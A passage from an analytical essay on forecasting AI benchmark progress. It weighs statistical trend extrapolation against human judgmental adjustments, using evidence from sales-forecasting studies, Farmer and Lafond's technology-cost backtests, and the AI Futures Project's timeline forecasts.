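It is less clear whether AI forecasters should distrust upward adjustments in general. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing, and AI developers have a similar interest in promoting their next model. But AI forecasters have often predicted too little progress, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6. Downward adjustments can also help less on the ECI, because the record rarely falls.

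At the fourth company, the retailer, forecasters' upward adjustments doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that these forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, and calling the result a forecast. The same confusion could arise with AI if someone preparing for a worst case gives a score that frontier models have only a 10% chance of reaching, and an analyst later grades it as a median forecast.

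### When the event is on the calendar

Most of these records don't show why staff changed a forecast, but the data in *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues, 2012) show which weeks had a promotion. This makes the study closer to a test of adjusting for a scheduled release. It analyses about 18,000 weekly forecasts for 169 products from a maker of household goods, and 1,515 of those forecasts were for weeks with promotions.

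In those weeks, the managers' forecasts were worse than the software's, although the software had no information about the promotions. The average error was 97% for the managers and 59% for the software. The median errors were much closer, at 50% and 47%. The software typically forecast about 30% too little, as one would expect, and the managers about 16% too much.

Trapero and colleagues then built a statistical model that estimated the effect of promotions from the results of past promotions. It had a lower overall error than either the software or the managers. Combining the model's forecasts with the managers' did best, so the managers must have had useful information that the model lacked.

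The equivalent for AI would be to start from the average gain of past record-setting models and adjust it only for specific evidence about the next model. That average is much less reliable than a promotion's usual effect, because the company had run hundreds of promotions, often for the same products. Epoch's series for reasoning models contains only twelve gains, which range from 0.3 to 6 points.

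Shops also choose the dates of their own promotions, whereas an outsider forecasting AI has to estimate whether a release will happen in time. The sales studies provide little evidence about how well people do that. Fildes and Goodwin checked whether staff had adjusted forecasts in the wrong direction because they expected a promotion's effect too early, and found no evidence of it. They also note that most construction projects finish later than planned, partly because planners are too optimistic. An AI developer's target date may deserve similar caution, although a company about to release a finished model faces fewer obstacles than one just starting a construction project.

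### Why people misuse good information

Experiments let researchers control what people know, which they can't do with company records. In *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, Goodwin and Fildes (1999) asked participants to forecast time series in which events such as promotions occasionally disrupted a regular pattern. The researchers varied how complex and noisy the series was, how well a cue predicted the event's effect, and whether participants saw a statistical forecast.

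The statistical forecast helped under some conditions, but people used it poorly. They changed it when it was already highly reliable and ignored it when it would have been an ideal starting point for an adjustment. Someone forecasting the ECI could make the first mistake by raising the trend forecast for an ordinary release, and the second by guessing an upcoming unusual model's score without looking at the trend.

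*Use and misuse of information* (2016) describes experiments in which people received a baseline forecast, the average sales increase from past promotions, and other details about each product. It reports that the details distracted them from the average and led them to underestimate the effect of the promotions, so optimism doesn't explain every error. The managers in Trapero and colleagues' study, by contrast, had overestimated the effect of promotions. In both cases, people would have done better to stay closer to the usual effect of past events.

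The largest recent review, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), reached a similar conclusion after reanalysing about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments reduced bias and improved accuracy for just over half of products, though results differed widely between datasets. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward ones were more likely to do harm. The researchers found only weak evidence that staff made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and staff seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead.

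Correcting the adjusted forecasts for their usual bias made them more accurate. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* uses an algorithm that learns how much weight to give human judgement. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, this was more accurate than letting people change the forecast directly. Both methods need a long record of one group's past adjustments. Few AI forecasters have published enough numerical forecasts to estimate their usual bias.

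There is also good evidence for human adjustment. Fildes and colleagues cite several studies of economic forecasting in which experts made statistical forecasts more accurate by allowing for special events. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* finds that letting merchants override forecasts raised profits by 4.92% on average in a large field experiment at a spare-parts chain. The article stresses that profit isn't the same as accuracy. An adjustment that makes forecasts slightly less accurate can still be worth making if it prevents the most expensive mistakes.

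### Trend forecasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. They used no information about coming products or inventions. Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. The forecast for τ years ahead takes the latest cost and adds τ times the average change over the past m years.

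In this model, shocks are permanent, so if a technology has an unusually good year, every later forecast starts from the lower cost. With an ordinary trend line, the same good year is a temporary departure, and the forecast returns to the line.

The errors grow for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and any mistake in the estimated yearly change gets multiplied by the number of years. If K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error, measured in units of K², is

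(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the brackets comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope. The fraction in front accounts for estimating K from only m changes. The table gives the square root of the result, which is the typical error in multiples of K.

| Years ahead | Trend fitted to 5 yearly changes | Trend fitted to 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
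| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts made from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each fitted to only five yearly changes. The errors grew much as the formula predicts as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could explain the difference by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. They chose the strength of this effect to match the errors, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

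Forecasts improved as the researchers used more past data, up to the 16 years they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. The sales forecasters in Fildes and Goodwin's study sometimes used only the last six months of data because they believed that older trends no longer applied, but they had apparently never tested this belief. There is better evidence that the pace of AI progress has changed, but the result is still a reason not to drop old data too readily.

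The formula also helps explain why the slope matters little in a short window. Error in the estimated slope adds τ/m times the squared error from new shocks. With two years of data, that is about 8% more for a forecast sixty days ahead and 50% more for one a year ahead. Most of the error in a sixty-day forecast would therefore come from shocks, and news about releases might help predict some of them.

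The ECI doesn't behave quite like these technologies, though. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest cost was more accurate than using a fitted line, especially over short periods. In the ECI replay, the fitted line did slightly better, probably because the next strong model tends to bring a larger gain after a long wait. Its average miss also hardly grew between 60 and 180 days, though the formula implies growth of at least 70%. The replay is too short to show whether this pattern will last.

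Some choices in the study probably made trends look more reliable than they are. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, but a forecaster at the start could not have known which ones those would be. They also had to use whatever data were available, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book. A technology's yearly cost is an average across many products and sales, whereas a single model can set the AI frontier.

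### Does extrapolation beat intuition?

The AI Futures Project says in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that its "best guess" is that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better historical record than intuition alone. It cites no comparison, but says that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted human-level AI by extrapolating computing power, seem to have done well compared with their contemporaries. This is weak support, because Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

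Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. But this is a single technology, and its promoters had an interest in low estimates. It was also one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out of their backtest, because its cost had risen.

The AI evidence is mixed. Ignoring past scores probably hurt some of the Cybench forecasters, but the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons, also a quantitative extrapolation, soon failed. The claim is about intuition used alone, whereas a forecaster who adjusts for releases usually starts from a trend. The sales studies are more relevant to whether to adjust a trend because they compare a statistical forecast with the same forecast after a person has changed it.

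The project's forecasters have disagreed with their models in both directions. An earlier model gave Eli Lifland a median of December 2028 for an AI system that codes better than the best humans. He distrusted the model and chose 2030, and in December 2025 he thought his date looked more accurate. By then a new model put the full automation of coding in late 2030, and he again chose a later date, mid-2032. Daniel Kokotajlo felt that this milestone was at most five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and moved his forecast later. The acceleration that METR reported in November 2026 favors Kokotajlo's original intuition over Lifland's later dates, but nobody can grade any of these forecasts until AI reaches the milestones.
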